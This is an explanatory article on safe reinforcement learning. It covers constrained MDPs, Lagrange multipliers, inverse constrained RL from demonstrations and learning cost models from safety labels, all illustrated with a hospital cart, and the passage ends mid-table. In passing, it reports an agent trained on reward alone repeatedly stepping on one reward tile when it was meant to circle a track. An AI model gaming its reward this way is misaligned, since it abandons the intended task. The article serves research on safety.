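# Learning cost models from human safety feedback instead of demonstrations

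## What is a cost model, and why would one be learned from people?

A cost model is a learned estimate of how unsafe a behaviour is. It assigns a number to anything a system might do, with higher numbers for less safe behaviour, and training uses these numbers to keep the system's cost under a limit while it improves at its task. Cost models are used in safe reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with systems that learn by trial and error where errors can hurt people. Engineers can write the cost function by hand in simple cases, but in harder ones researchers estimate it by observing people who act carefully or by asking people to judge what the system did.

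Reinforcement learning treats a task as a series of steps. At each step the system is in some state, takes an action and receives a reward, a number for progress on the task. The policy is the rule that picks the action, usually a neural network with some randomness in its choices. One run of the policy, step by step, is a trajectory, and a contiguous piece of a run is a segment. Training changes the policy so that the total reward per run goes up on average. (For a language model, the prompt can play the part of the state and the whole response can count as one action.)

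Suppose a hospital cart making deliveries at night can go past a ward where patients are sleeping, which takes 6 minutes, or around it, which takes 10. The reward is −1 per minute, so the two routes earn −6 and −10, and any competent training procedure will produce a policy that goes past the ward every time. The reward doesn't account for noise, and no one has given the cart a rule to keep away from the ward at night.

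### Reward, cost and limit

The standard way to put the missing part in is a constrained Markov decision process: an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with a cost function beside the reward and a cap on the total cost. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, write it in essentially this form:

$$\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

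Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward and $c$ the cost. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The cost limit $d$ is also called the threshold or the budget.

Suppose a night trip past the ward has a cost of 1, any other trip has a cost of 0, and there is no discounting. If the policy sends the cart past the ward on a share $p$ of its night trips, the average reward is $-10 + 4p$ and the average cost is $p$. With a cost limit of 0, the cart must go around every night. With a limit of 0.1, it can pass the ward on up to one night trip in ten. Each of those trips saves four minutes, so the best policy makes as many of them as the limit allows, for an average reward of −9.6.

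Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call a limit hard when it equals the lowest cost that any run can have, usually zero, and soft when it is higher. Under a soft limit, some runs may cost far more than $d$ if enough others cost less, so a policy can meet the limit on average and still cause a rare disaster. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) lists two alternatives to bounding the average: capping the probability that a run's total cost exceeds the limit, and capping the expected overshoot. According to Li and colleagues, though, the bound on the average remains the usual form.

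### The Lagrange multiplier

Most training algorithms can only maximise one number. The Lagrange multiplier, written $\lambda$, folds the cost into the reward with a weight that changes during training:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

For any given $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is constant, so the policy trains on reward minus weighted cost, $r - \lambda c$. The algorithm then raises $\lambda$ in proportion to the excess if the average cost is over the limit, and lowers it, though never below zero, if the cost is under the limit (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021, *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*).

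Suppose the cart has a limit of 0.1, $\lambda$ starts at 0, and each update adds the cost minus the limit to $\lambda$. At first the cart goes past the ward on every trip, so the cost is 1 and $\lambda$ rises by 0.9 per update, reaching 4.5 after five updates. The short route is then worth −6 − 4.5 = −10.5, which is worse than −10, so the cart switches to the long route. The cost is now 0, so $\lambda$ falls by 0.1 per update until it drops below 4 and the cart switches back. Over many updates, the cart goes past the ward a tenth of the time, as the limit allows.

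No stage of that cycle gives the intended policy, however. At each stage the cart either always passes the ward or never does, whereas the intended policy takes the short route at random, one time in ten. When $\lambda$ is exactly 4, every value of $p$ scores the same, so maximising reward minus weighted cost gives no reason to prefer the intended policy. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post that draws much of its theory from Eitan Altman's book, makes the general argument that even the best fixed weight cannot replace the constraint, because the best policy under a constraint may need to randomise, while an ordinary single-reward problem always has a best policy that does not. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also points out that several policies can maximise the same weighted reward, and both works respond by letting the weight change.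 In the blog post's small simulation, the policy settles down if it changes slowly and the multiplier changes quickly. If the speeds are reversed, as they are in most papers that separate the two, the policy keeps swinging between extremes.

Randomising is also awkward to defend, because the hospital would have to explain to a patient that the cart's route that night was chosen at random. A hard limit removes this difficulty, since any $\lambda$ above 4 sends the cart around every time.

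### Why not just put a penalty in the reward?

If the hospital wants no night trips past the ward, an engineer could write a penalty of 5 into the reward instead of using a multiplier. This works as long as the shortcut saves 4 minutes. But if building work lengthens the long route to 12 minutes, the shortcut saves 6, which outweighs the penalty, and the cart starts passing the ward again even though nobody changed a safety setting. A limit of zero rules out these trips in both cases.

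Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue this for deep learning in general. A penalty weight sets how much the requirement counts relative to the task, but it doesn't directly set the level of compliance. People therefore find a workable weight by trial and error, and each guess takes a full training run. In one experiment that they replicated, finding the weight that would remove half of a neural network's parameters took seven runs, whereas a constrained method can reach that target in one.

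Roy and colleagues measured how much harder it gets to find penalty weights that work as requirements are added. They trained an agent in a video-game arena to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time and staying out of lava 99% of the time, and they tried seven penalty weights for each requirement. Of the 49 combinations, two produced a policy that met both requirements and still did the task well. When they added a third requirement, not running out of energy, none of the 343 combinations did. Grid search is crude, and they grant that expert knowledge or a better search method would help somewhat.

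For some constrained problems, no penalty weight gives the correct solution. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, while keeping $\sin x$ no larger than some $\epsilon$ below 1. The solution is $x = \arcsin \epsilon$. A penalised version minimises $\cos x + k \sin x$, which is concave on that interval, so its minimum is always at an endpoint. The endpoint $\pi/2$ violates the constraint, while 0 satisfies it with more margin than needed and gives the worst possible value of the objective.

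Their remaining complaint is more about accountability than optimisation. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes a safety requirement but looks like routine tuning, whereas raising a stated limit from 0 to 0.1 is a visible change that people can object to.

Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for quantities that really are preferences to trade off, and they concede that constrained problems can be hard to solve and that a limit which holds on training data may fail on new data. Their criticism also excludes penalties that apply only to the excess over the limit. According to *CSPO* (2026), smooth versions of these penalties typically match the constrained problem only as the coefficient goes to infinity, and large coefficients can make training noisy and the behaviour overcautious. With a constraint, somebody still has to choose the limit. Roy and colleagues suggest costs that are always 0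 or 1, so that the limit can be read as a frequency. The cart's cost is of this kind, so a ward manager can debate whether "at most one trip in ten" is the right limit.

### Why the cost function is hard to write

So far the cost function has been given. The cart's takes one line of code, but a cost function for driving is much harder to write. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, point out that the reward for a self-driving car can be as simple as the time to the destination, whereas the cost has to cover aggressive lane changes, risky overtakes and every other unsafe thing a car can do. To define "aggressive", someone has to decide how sharply a car may cut in, and people disagree about that. The function also has to account for neighbouring vehicles and pedestrians, which can require a lot of computation in a detailed simulator.

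In Liu and colleagues' example of merging onto a highway, a small gap between cars is fine in good weather with slow, dense traffic but dangerous in bad weather with fast, sparse traffic. A rule that assigns a cost to any gap below a fixed distance would therefore penalize safe merges in a traffic jam and miss dangerous ones in the rain. A designer can add terms for weather, speed and congestion, and then for whatever else turns out to be missing. A passenger who could never write the function can still say immediately that the last overtake was too close, and learned cost models are meant to use such judgements.

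### Five ways to get the information

People can give a learner information about constraints through five elicitation channels. With demonstrations, a porter pushes the cart around the ward every night, and the learner infers from the longer route that something is wrong with the shorter one. With safety labels, a night nurse watches all or part of a recorded run and marks it safe or unsafe. With preference comparisons, the nurse sees two runs and picks the safer one. With written rules, someone states a constraint in plain language, such as "keep away from the wards at night". With queries, the learner chooses what to ask, such as whether the shorter route is all right at noon. The reply to a query may be a label, a comparison or a sentence, so this channel overlaps with the others.

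A comparison is a verdict, and a cost is a number. The usual bridge between them is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Li and colleagues state it for costs. If $C(\tau)$ is the total cost of trajectory $\tau$, the probability that a person prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ is

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\big(C(\tau_2) - C(\tau_1)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(C(\tau_2) - C(\tau_1))}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Two runs of equal cost give a coin toss. If the run past the ward costs 1 more than the run around it, the model predicts that people will prefer the run around it 73% of the time; if it costs 3 more, 95%. Training adjusts the cost model until the predicted probabilities fit the verdicts that people actually gave. Only the difference between two costs enters the formula, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing. Safe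 RLHF, a method for keeping a language model's harmfulness under a limit, builds on this model too.

### Requirements that nobody states

People leave many requirements out of their requests. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested how AI agents handle this. For example, a user might tell an agent to delete old documents to free up space, and assume it will keep active projects and files with no backup. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every hidden requirement in 48.3% of 205 scenarios. The researchers had removed scenarios that no leading model failed, so this figure doesn't measure success on everyday requests. People leave requirements unstated for different reasons, and the reason affects whether anyone can elicit the requirement from them at all.

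People leave some requirements unstated because they seem too obvious to mention. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a robot rewarded only for moving a box will probably knock over a vase on the way. The designer should have specified the task "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) explain that people overlook the preference for an intact vase because it is already satisfied. Software engineers have the same problem with customers. *Discovering Requirements*, a textbook page from Kansas State University, gives the example of a nurse who thinks of volume in cubic centimetres and would not expect an outsider to think in anything else. The sleeping ward is another such requirement, which any nurse would mention if asked.

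Shah and colleagues also tried to infer such requirements without asking, using only the fact that a person had been living in the room and the vase was still intact. Their simulated robot went around the vase. In a second room, the vase stood far from any route the person would have taken. The intact vase was therefore not evidence that the person had taken care to avoid it, and the robot broke it.

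People recognise other requirements only when they see them. Boehm (2000) shortens "I'll know it when I see it" to IKIWISI in *Requirements that handle IKIWISI, COTS, and rapid change*, and *Risk reduction through prototyping*, a chapter in a software textbook, opens with a user saying this to an analyst. *Unknown knowns*, a paper on tacit knowledge, includes the case of a person who tries hard to pass on what they know but cannot put it into words. A nurse probably could not say at what speed, in metres per second, a cart becomes a nuisance beside a bed. She would recognise it if one went by, so showing her a few runs gets a better answer than asking her for a rule, which she could give only vaguely.

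There are also requirements that nobody has foreseen. *Requirements elicitation towards the unknown unknowns* (2013), a survey of the field, treats these as the most difficult question. The Kansas State page's category of "undreamed" requirements comes close, but it mostly covers useful features the customer has not imagined, and in safety the unimagined thing is a hazard. Suppose the hospital buys a dozen carts and sends them all the long way round. At some hour they might bunch up in the corridor that a resuscitation team needs. Before that happens, no nurse or engineer knows of the requirement, even tacitly, so no interview will reveal it. People would condemn the blocked corridor on sight, but somebody has to show it to them first, preferably in a simulator.

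## What can demonstrations reveal about constraints, and what do they leave undetermined?

The porter's nightly detours suggest that something is wrong with the shorter route past the ward. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning makes this kind of inference algorithmically. It takes a task reward and a set of demonstrations, and searches for constraints that would explain the demonstrator's behavior.

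The older technique of inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the whole reward from behaviour, but many rewards fit the same behaviour. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the extreme case of a reward that is zero everywhere, which fits any demonstration because it makes every policy optimal. They avoid much of this ambiguity by taking the task reward as known and inferring only the constraints missing from it. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, make the same choice because the main task is usually easier to write down than the constraints.

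### How a detour becomes evidence

Scobee and Sastry model the demonstrator as someone who prefers better runs but doesn't always pick the best one. If $R(\tau)$ is the total reward of a run $\tau$ and $C$ is a set of constraints, the probability of seeing that run is

$$P(\tau \mid C) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau)}}{Z(C)} \;\text{ if } \tau \text{ respects } C, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

where $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{\beta R}$ over all the runs that $C$ permits. The number $\beta$ describes how closely the demonstrator sticks to the task. At zero the choice is random, and at high values the demonstrator nearly always takes the best run available.

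The cart's reward is −6 on the short route and −10 on the long one. With $\beta = 1$ and no constraint, the porter takes the long route with probability $1/(1+e^4)$, or about 0.018. If the ward is off limits at night, the porter takes the long route with probability 1. Each detour therefore multiplies the odds of a constraint by about 56. An engineer who initially gave such a rule a 1% chance should raise that to 36% after one detour and 97% after two.

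These figures depend heavily on $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.5$, a porter under no constraint would take the long route about one time in eight, so each detour multiplies the odds of a constraint by only 8.4. After two detours, the engineer would assign the constraint a probability of 42%.

Scobee and Sastry don't use a 1% prior. Their algorithm treats all candidate constraints as equally plausible at the start and picks the one that raises the likelihood of the demonstrations most. The rewards of the demonstrated runs are fixed, so a constraint can only help by shrinking $Z(C)$, which makes every remaining run more probable. The procedure goes like this:

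1. Work out how the demonstrator would probably behave if there were no constraints.
2. For each candidate (a single state, action or feature of the environment), compute what share of those expected runs would involve it.
3. Throw out any candidate that appears in a demonstration, and ban the remaining one with the largest share.
4. Recompute the expected behaviour under the ban and repeat, until another ban would barely bring it closer to the demonstrations.

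Without the stopping rule, the best explanation is always to ban everything that the demonstrator didn't do. Choosing $i$ bans greedily is guaranteed to rule out runs with at least $1-(1-1/i)^i$ of the total probability that the best set of $i$ bans could rule out. This fraction is 75% for two bans and never less than 63%. The guarantee bounds how much of the behaviour the bans account for, but doesn't ensure that they are the true ones.

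Scobee and Sastry also tried the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. They estimated the reward from people crossing the empty room, then ran the algorithm on the walks with the obstacle in place. The algorithm located the obstacle but missed some of the squares it covered and wrongly marked three free squares as blocked.

### Learning the constraint with a neural network

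This procedure needs a finite list of states and a known model of how actions change them. Neither is available for a simulated walking robot whose state consists of 113 numbers. Anwar and colleagues therefore replaced the list of bans with a neural network, $\zeta$, whose output for each state and action is close to 1 if the step is allowed and close to 0 if it isn't. The cost of a step is $1-\zeta$. The score of a whole run is the product of the scores of its steps, so a single forbidden step brings it close to 0.

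Training alternates between the policy and the network. The policy maximises the known reward while a Lagrange multiplier keeps the current cost under a very small limit. The network then changes in the direction

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla \log \zeta(\tau_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \nabla \log \zeta(\hat\tau_j)$$

where the $\tau_i$ are the demonstrations and the $\hat\tau_j$ are runs of the current policy. This pushes $\zeta$ up wherever the demonstrator went and down wherever the policy goes, and the two effects cancel where both go. At first the cart goes past the ward and the porter doesn't, so $\zeta$ falls in that corridor. Once it has fallen far enough, the cart goes around too, and there is no difference left to learn from. An extra term penalises low values of $\zeta$, so that the network bans no more than the demonstrations require.

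In one of the paper's tests, an agent was meant to travel clockwise around a track and got a reward each time it entered a tile with a dollar sign. An agent trained on the reward alone stepped back and forth on one such tile, which earned more reward than going around. An agent trained with constraints learned from demonstrations performed at the expert's level. A variant of a standard imitation method did equally well, both in this test and in one where simulated robots had to stay out of a forbidden area.

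The difference appeared when Anwar and colleagues transferred constraints learned on a four-legged robot to a different robot, and to a copy of the original with two legs disabled. The constraints from their own method still gave expert-level performance. Those from the imitation method, and from a simple classifier trained to tell demonstrations from other runs, led to no violations but banned so much that the robots earned less reward than robots with no constraints. A violation rate of zero alone is therefore weak evidence that a method has learned useful constraints.

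### What the benchmark found

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) compares these methods in seven common settings, with less encouraging results. Five settings use simulated robots that must not go past a certain point. The other two use highway scenarios reconstructed from recordings of real traffic, with either a speed limit of 40 metres per second or a minimum gap of 20 metres. The table gives the share of test runs that broke the true constraint.

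| Setting | Simple classifier | Imitation variant | Maximum entropy | Distribution over constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 47% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Ant | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Pendulum | 58% | 100% | 73% | 39% |
| Walker | 0% | 0% | 19% | 7% |
| Swimmer | 84% | 42% | 88% | 59% |
| Highway, speed | 33% | 14% | 31% | 24% |
| Highway, gap | 33% | 19% | 41% | 31% |

The maximum-entropy column shows results for Anwar and colleagues' method. The last column shows results for the benchmark team's own method, which learns a range of plausible constraints instead of a single best guess and so produces more cautious policies. It did best overall, but no method was best in every test. The imitation variant had the lowest violation rates on the highway, but it drove badly. Its average reward in the speed test was −19.3, while the other three methods were all within about one point of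 zero.

These constraints are very simple. The half-cheetah only has to keep one coordinate above −3, and the standard method still broke that rule in 40% of runs. The conditions were also favourable. The demonstrations came from artificial agents trained with the true constraint, because nobody knows exactly what constraints human drivers follow. The researchers also chose thresholds that an agent could earn more reward by ignoring, whereas a hospital can't be sure that this is true of its own rules.

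### What a careful demonstrator doesn't show

Suppose the porter has another errand, from the kitchen to the canteen, which takes 5 minutes by the best route and 15 by a route past the ward. The porter will take the 5-minute route whether or not there is a rule about the ward. Each trip multiplies the odds that there is a rule by $1+e^{-10}$, or about 1.00005, so a thousand trips raise the odds by less than 5%. If no possible route goes near the ward, the trips don't change the odds at all.

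Demonstrations reveal a constraint only if it binds, meaning that the demonstrator could have done better by breaking it. One of the grid worlds in Scobee and Sastry has a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal is off to the right, so an agent would hardly ever make that move, and after 100 demonstrations the algorithm had not identified the ban. This is the correct inference from the data, but the ban still applies when someone gives the agent a different goal.

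Even a clear detour may have another explanation. If the short corridor is blocked, the porter takes the long route with probability 1, exactly as under a rule about sleeping patients. If the engineer gives each explanation a 1% prior, each has a probability of 49% after two detours, and further detours can't separate them. The porter might instead enjoy chatting with a colleague on the long route and value the chat at 8 minutes. Such a porter would go that way 98% of the time, so each detour favours a rule over a chat by a factor of only 1.02. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, most methods assume a known reward because various combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. This assumption removes the ambiguity within the model, but if the assumed reward leaves out the chat, the algorithm will attribute the chat's effect to a constraint.

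Demonstrators also make mistakes. In Scobee and Sastry's model, a run that breaks a constraint has probability zero, so a single shortcut past the ward rules the constraint out, no matter how many detours came before it. A model that allows for mistakes might assume that a porter who knows the rule breaks it on 5% of nights. After two detours and one shortcut, the engineer would then be 59% confident that the constraint exists, and a third detour would raise this to 99%. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, performance got worse as the share of demonstrations containing violations rose from 20% to 50% and then 80%. The maximum-entropy method was the most robust, though its performance also dropped sharply at 80%.

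Soft limits cause a related problem, because a porter who is allowed to pass the ward one night in ten will sometimes pass it without making a mistake. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) addresses soft limits with a similar alternating scheme, which adjusts the cost function against all the policies found so far and stops when the latest policy behaves enough like the demonstrator.

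Demonstrations are also hard to interpret because the demonstrator and the robot have different bodies. Scobee and Sastry count both a speed limit and a weak engine as constraints on a car. The two can't be distinguished from driving data alone, although only the speed limit applies to a car with a better engine. Similarly, a porter may avoid a ramp because a loaded cart is heavy to push, which needn't stop a motorized cart. Missing a constraint that applies only to the robot is more dangerous. A porter in soft shoes might walk past a ward that a robot with a humming motor should avoid, and the demonstrations would then count as evidence that the robot can use the corridor. When Anwar and colleagues transferred constraints to a robot without legs, they relearned them from position alone, because the rest of the original robot's state described parts that the new one lacked. That works for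 a rule about places, but not for one about noise or force.

Finally, the demonstrations contain no unsafe behaviour, so they don't show exactly where the boundary is. A ban on one spot in the ward corridor would explain the porter's detours, but so would a ban on every corridor the porter never used. The algorithms tend to choose the smaller ban, but that preference is built into them and doesn't come from the data. It is arguably the wrong preference for safety, since a ban that is too small lets the cart do harm, while one that is too large mostly causes delays.

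### When can a constraint be recovered exactly?

Demonstrations can sometimes fully determine the constraints. *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (Papadimitriou and Li, 2023) studies systems with linear dynamics, a quadratic objective and constraints of the form $c^\top x \le d$, where $x$ is a state with $n$ components. An optimal demonstrator moves to the constraint boundary, where $c^\top x = d$, whenever that improves the objective. Someone who knows $d$ and can identify $n$ linearly independent boundary states for each constraint can find $c$ exactly by solving a set of linear equations.

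In two dimensions, this means that two points determine a line. Suppose the edge of a forbidden zone on the hospital's floor plan is $c_1x_1 + c_2x_2 = 10$, and the porter touches it at the points (2, 4) and (6, 2). The equations $2c_1 + 4c_2 = 10$ and $6c_1 + 2c_2 = 10$ have only one solution, $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = 2$. If we had only one of those points, any line through it would fit.

Papadimitriou and Li call their assumptions strong. In practice, nobody knows how many constraints there are or when one was limiting the demonstrator. For that case, they search for constraints that make the demonstrations as close to optimal as possible. They prove that the search for a single constraint converges to a stationary point, which may not be the true constraint.

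If $d$ is also unknown, the demonstrations determine $c$ and $d$ only up to a common scale. Rescaling both leaves the boundary in the same place, but their values no longer measure how bad it is to cross it. Cost models have this problem more generally. Anwar and colleagues note that under a hard limit, any positive cost works for a forbidden step, and they use 1 for all of them. For example, if a porter never wakes a patient and never runs one over, the demonstrations don't show which is worse.

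### More tasks and unknown rewards

The obvious remedy for constraints that don't bind is to collect demonstrations of more tasks. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) learns functions that keep a robot inside a safe set. It also describes a multi-task version, in which each task has its own expert and known reward, and the learner looks for one constraint that accounts for all the experts' behavior.

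This can help the cart learn rules it had missed and discard ones it had wrongly inferred. If the best route for a new errand passes the ward and the porter takes a different one, the detour reveals the rule. If a porter on another errand uses a corridor that the cart had wrongly banned, the cart can lift the ban. When porters use the ward corridor by day but avoid it at night, a permanent blockage no longer plausibly explains the detour. If a dozen porters do this, one porter's fondness for chatting doesn't plausibly explain it either.

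Rare cases remain a problem, though. If a rule binds on one errand in 200, a log of 100 errands has a 61% chance of including none where it binds. A learner could do better by requesting the demonstrations it needs, or by having people rank the ones it has.

We can also drop the assumption of a known reward. Liu and colleagues note in their survey that a policy's average cost is linear in how often it visits each state and takes each action there. So if two policies keep to the cost limit, a policy that chooses between them by coin toss at the start of each run does too. The same is true of any mixture of safe demonstrations, whatever the demonstrators were trying to achieve. Finding the best mixture for a new task is then a linear programme, and the survey lists a method by Lindner and colleagues under that framework.

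A limitation of this approach is that the learner can only recombine what people have already done. If every porter has gone around the ward, the cart will too, and it cannot learn from the data whether it may use a third corridor that no porter has tried.

### Does constraint inference need its own method?

The neural method nests three searches, for the cost function, the multiplier and the policy. According to the blog post *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, this arrangement may be harder to solve than ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, even though knowing the reward was supposed to make the problem easier.

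*Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024), the paper behind that post, showed that the multiplier is often redundant. A cost of 1 with a multiplier of 4.5 has the same effect on the cart as a cost of 4.5 with no multiplier. If the learner can choose any cost function and also any positive multiple of it, it can learn the scaled version directly. The paper also proved that constraint inference is a case of inverse reinforcement learning under stronger assumptions, with rewards and costs that are linear combinations of the same features.

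This is consistent with the result that no fixed weight makes the cart pass the ward exactly one night in ten, because that result concerns policies that only maximise reward minus weighted cost. The maximum-entropy version, which Hugessen and colleagues used in their experiments, also rewards randomness. The cart then passes the ward with probability $1/(1+e^{\lambda-4})$, which equals 0.1 when $\lambda$ is about 6.2.

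On the benchmark's five simulated robots, Hugessen and colleagues' basic version broke constraints less often than the maximum-entropy constraint method on nearly every summary measure. After some modifications, it also earned significantly more reward. The most useful change was a penalty for assigning any cost to the demonstrators' behavior. When 20%, 50% or 80% of the half-cheetah demonstrations contained violations, both approaches kept violation rates near zero. Hugessen and colleagues don't claim that their approach is better in all cases, because their results varied a lot between training runs and the two approaches used different algorithms to train the policy.

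Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that including the constraint in a corrected reward makes the problem less complex, but the result transfers less well to new environments. For example, a learned correction of −5 for passing the ward would fail after the hospital's building work, just as the engineer's fixed penalty did.

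Hugessen and colleagues treat the learned correction as a cost in the new environment and fit a new multiplier there. The multiplier would then rise until the cart went around the ward again. This is right if the porter took that route to protect patients' sleep. But if the porter took it to chat with a colleague, the cart would now go the long way no matter how much time that wasted.

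## How do safe-or-unsafe labels become a cost function?

The porter's detours couldn't show whether the porter was protecting the patients' sleep or going to meet a colleague. A night nurse watching recordings of the cart can settle this by marking the runs past the ward as unsafe. If the cart takes a third corridor that no porter has used, she can mark that run as safe. Labels can therefore cover behaviour that careful demonstrators never show. But the nurse gives one label to a whole run, or to a piece of it, and the cost function must assign a number to every step.

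Chirra and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), infers the cost of each step from labels on longer stretches of a run. It assumes that the engineers already know the reward and the cost limit, and that each step is either safe, with a cost of 0, or unsafe, with a cost of 1. In each round of training, the current policy produces some runs, and a person labels those with enough unfamiliar states. The cost model learns from the labels collected so far, and the policy then trains on the reward and the estimated cost, using a Lagrange multiplier.

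### From segments to steps

The person watches a whole run and then labels it in segments of equal length, marking a segment unsafe if any step in it is unsafe. Chirra and colleagues chose this rule because they expected people to be less consistent if they had to count unsafe steps or go by their overall impression.

Under this rule, a segment is safe only if all its steps are. If $p(s,a)$ is the model's probability that a step is safe, the probability that the segment from step $i$ to step $j$ is safe is

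$$p(\tau_{i:j}) = \prod_{t=i}^{j} p(s_t,a_t)$$

Training the model to make the labels as likely as possible under this formula is difficult for long segments, because a product of many numbers below 1 is tiny. An untrained network might give every step a probability of 0.5. A segment of 10 steps then has about one chance in a thousand of being safe, and for 500 steps, the length of a whole run in some of the experiments, the chance is about $10^{-151}$. The untrained model therefore predicts that every long segment is almost certainly unsafe, so an unsafe label barely changes it, while a safe label produces a huge error. When Chirra and colleagues tried to train on whole runs this way, the gradients that drive learning quickly vanished or exploded.

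They replaced this objective with a surrogate loss, which is easier to minimise. In the original loss, an unsafe label raises $1-\prod p$, the probability that at least one step is unsafe. The surrogate uses $\prod (1-p)$, the probability that all of them are. The loss then splits into a separate term for each step:

$$L = -\sum_{\text{safe segments}} \sum_t \log p(s_t,a_t) \;-\; \sum_{\text{unsafe segments}} \sum_t \log\big(1-p(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

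Training with the surrogate loss is ordinary classification, in which every step takes the label of its segment. Those labels are wrong for most steps in a typical unsafe run. But the surrogate loss is an upper bound on the original loss, so reducing it limits how large the original can be.

The value of $p$ that minimises the surrogate is the share of a step's appearances that fall in safe segments. The cost model gives the step a cost of 1 if this share is below one half, and 0 otherwise.

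### Why the errors fall on the side of caution

Suppose a harmless doorway leads to both the pharmacy and the ward. The nurse labels 80 runs through it, marking the 30 that go to the pharmacy safe and the 50 that continue past the ward unsafe. The pharmacy corridor appears only in safe runs, so it scores 1, and the ward corridor scores 0. The doorway scores 30/80, or 0.375, so the model wrongly marks it unsafe.

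This problem comes from the surrogate loss, not from the nurse's labels. If she never makes a mistake, a single safe run through the doorway proves that the doorway is safe, because otherwise she would have labeled that run unsafe. The original loss follows this logic, but the surrogate replaces it with a majority vote. An advantage of the vote is that one mistaken "safe" label on a run past the ward isn't enough to classify the ward as safe.

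If the labels are correct, the model never treats an unsafe step as safe. Every segment containing an unsafe step is labeled unsafe, so the step's share of safe segments is 0 and its cost is 1. The learned cost can therefore overestimate the true cost but not underestimate it, so any policy that keeps the learned cost under the limit also keeps the true cost under it.

Chirra and colleagues prove this guarantee for error-free labels and data that include every combination of state and action at least once, but neither condition is realistic. If the cart enters a corridor that doesn't appear in the labelled runs, the network's cost estimate may be too low. Random labelling errors do less damage, because an unsafe step keeps its cost as long as more than half of the segments that contain it are labelled correctly. If a nurse overlooks a third of the trips past the ward, the model would still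 learn to avoid the ward. But if the recordings have no sound, she may not realise that the cart is waking people, and she could mark nearly all of those trips as safe.

Overestimating cost also restricts the cart unnecessarily. With a limit of zero, the cart can't use the doorway, so it can't deliver to the pharmacy if there is no other route. Under a soft limit, harmless trips through the doorway use up the allowance. Chirra and colleagues suggest raising the limit by a constant $\delta$ to compensate. The guarantee holds only if $\delta$ is no larger than the overestimate, which nobody knows in advance. In the one task where they tried it, larger values of $\delta$ gave better performance.

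More labels would also help, if the cart kept using the doorway. Twenty more safe runs would bring the count to 50 out of 100, enough for the model to mark the doorway as safe. But once the model marks it as unsafe, the cart avoids it, and those 20 runs never happen. If the model instead underestimates the danger of a place, the cart goes there and the nurse's objections correct the estimate. Chirra and colleagues suspect that the failure to correct overestimates is one reason their agents became overcautious when they kept only recent labels.

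### How long should a segment be?

Shorter segments reduce the doorway problem. If the nurse gives a separate label to the part of each run up to the doorway, that part is safe in all 80 runs. But the bias is only certain to disappear when each segment is a single step, which means a 500-step run needs 500 labels instead of one.

Some tasks leave little choice but to label short segments. In the driving experiments, the untrained policy drove so badly that every long segment would have been unsafe, and labels that are all the same carry no information. For example, if each step independently has a 1 in 20 chance of being unsafe, only 0.6% of 100-step segments are entirely safe. In tasks with small obstacles, the robot touches an obstacle for only a few steps out of 1,000, so a label for the whole run gives little information about which steps were unsafe. Chirra and colleagues used single-step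 labels in both cases and one label per run everywhere else.

With one label per run, each task took between about 650 and 4,200 labels. With one label per step, one of the obstacle tasks took 7.9 million labels, from 7,892 runs of 1,000 steps each. At one label per second, a person would need 91 days without a break to provide them. In all the experiments, a script that knew the true cost function simulated the feedback.

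### What RLSF achieved with simulated labels

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on 11 benchmark tasks against a standard constrained algorithm that had the true cost function. In 7 of them, RLSF's average reward was at least about 80% of the reward from the other algorithm's best run, which is a stricter test than comparing averages. RLSF also did better overall than two methods that imitate good runs and avoid bad ones, even though those methods got a label for every run.

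The table shows six of the tasks. Point and Car are simple simulated robots. In Circle, they go around a circle without crossing two boundary lines. In Goal, they have to reach a target among obstacles, and in Push, they also have to push a block to the target. Walker is a two-legged robot with a speed limit.

| Task | Labels | Reward, relative to best known-cost run | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 890 | 80% | 1.9% of steps unsafe, limit 0 |
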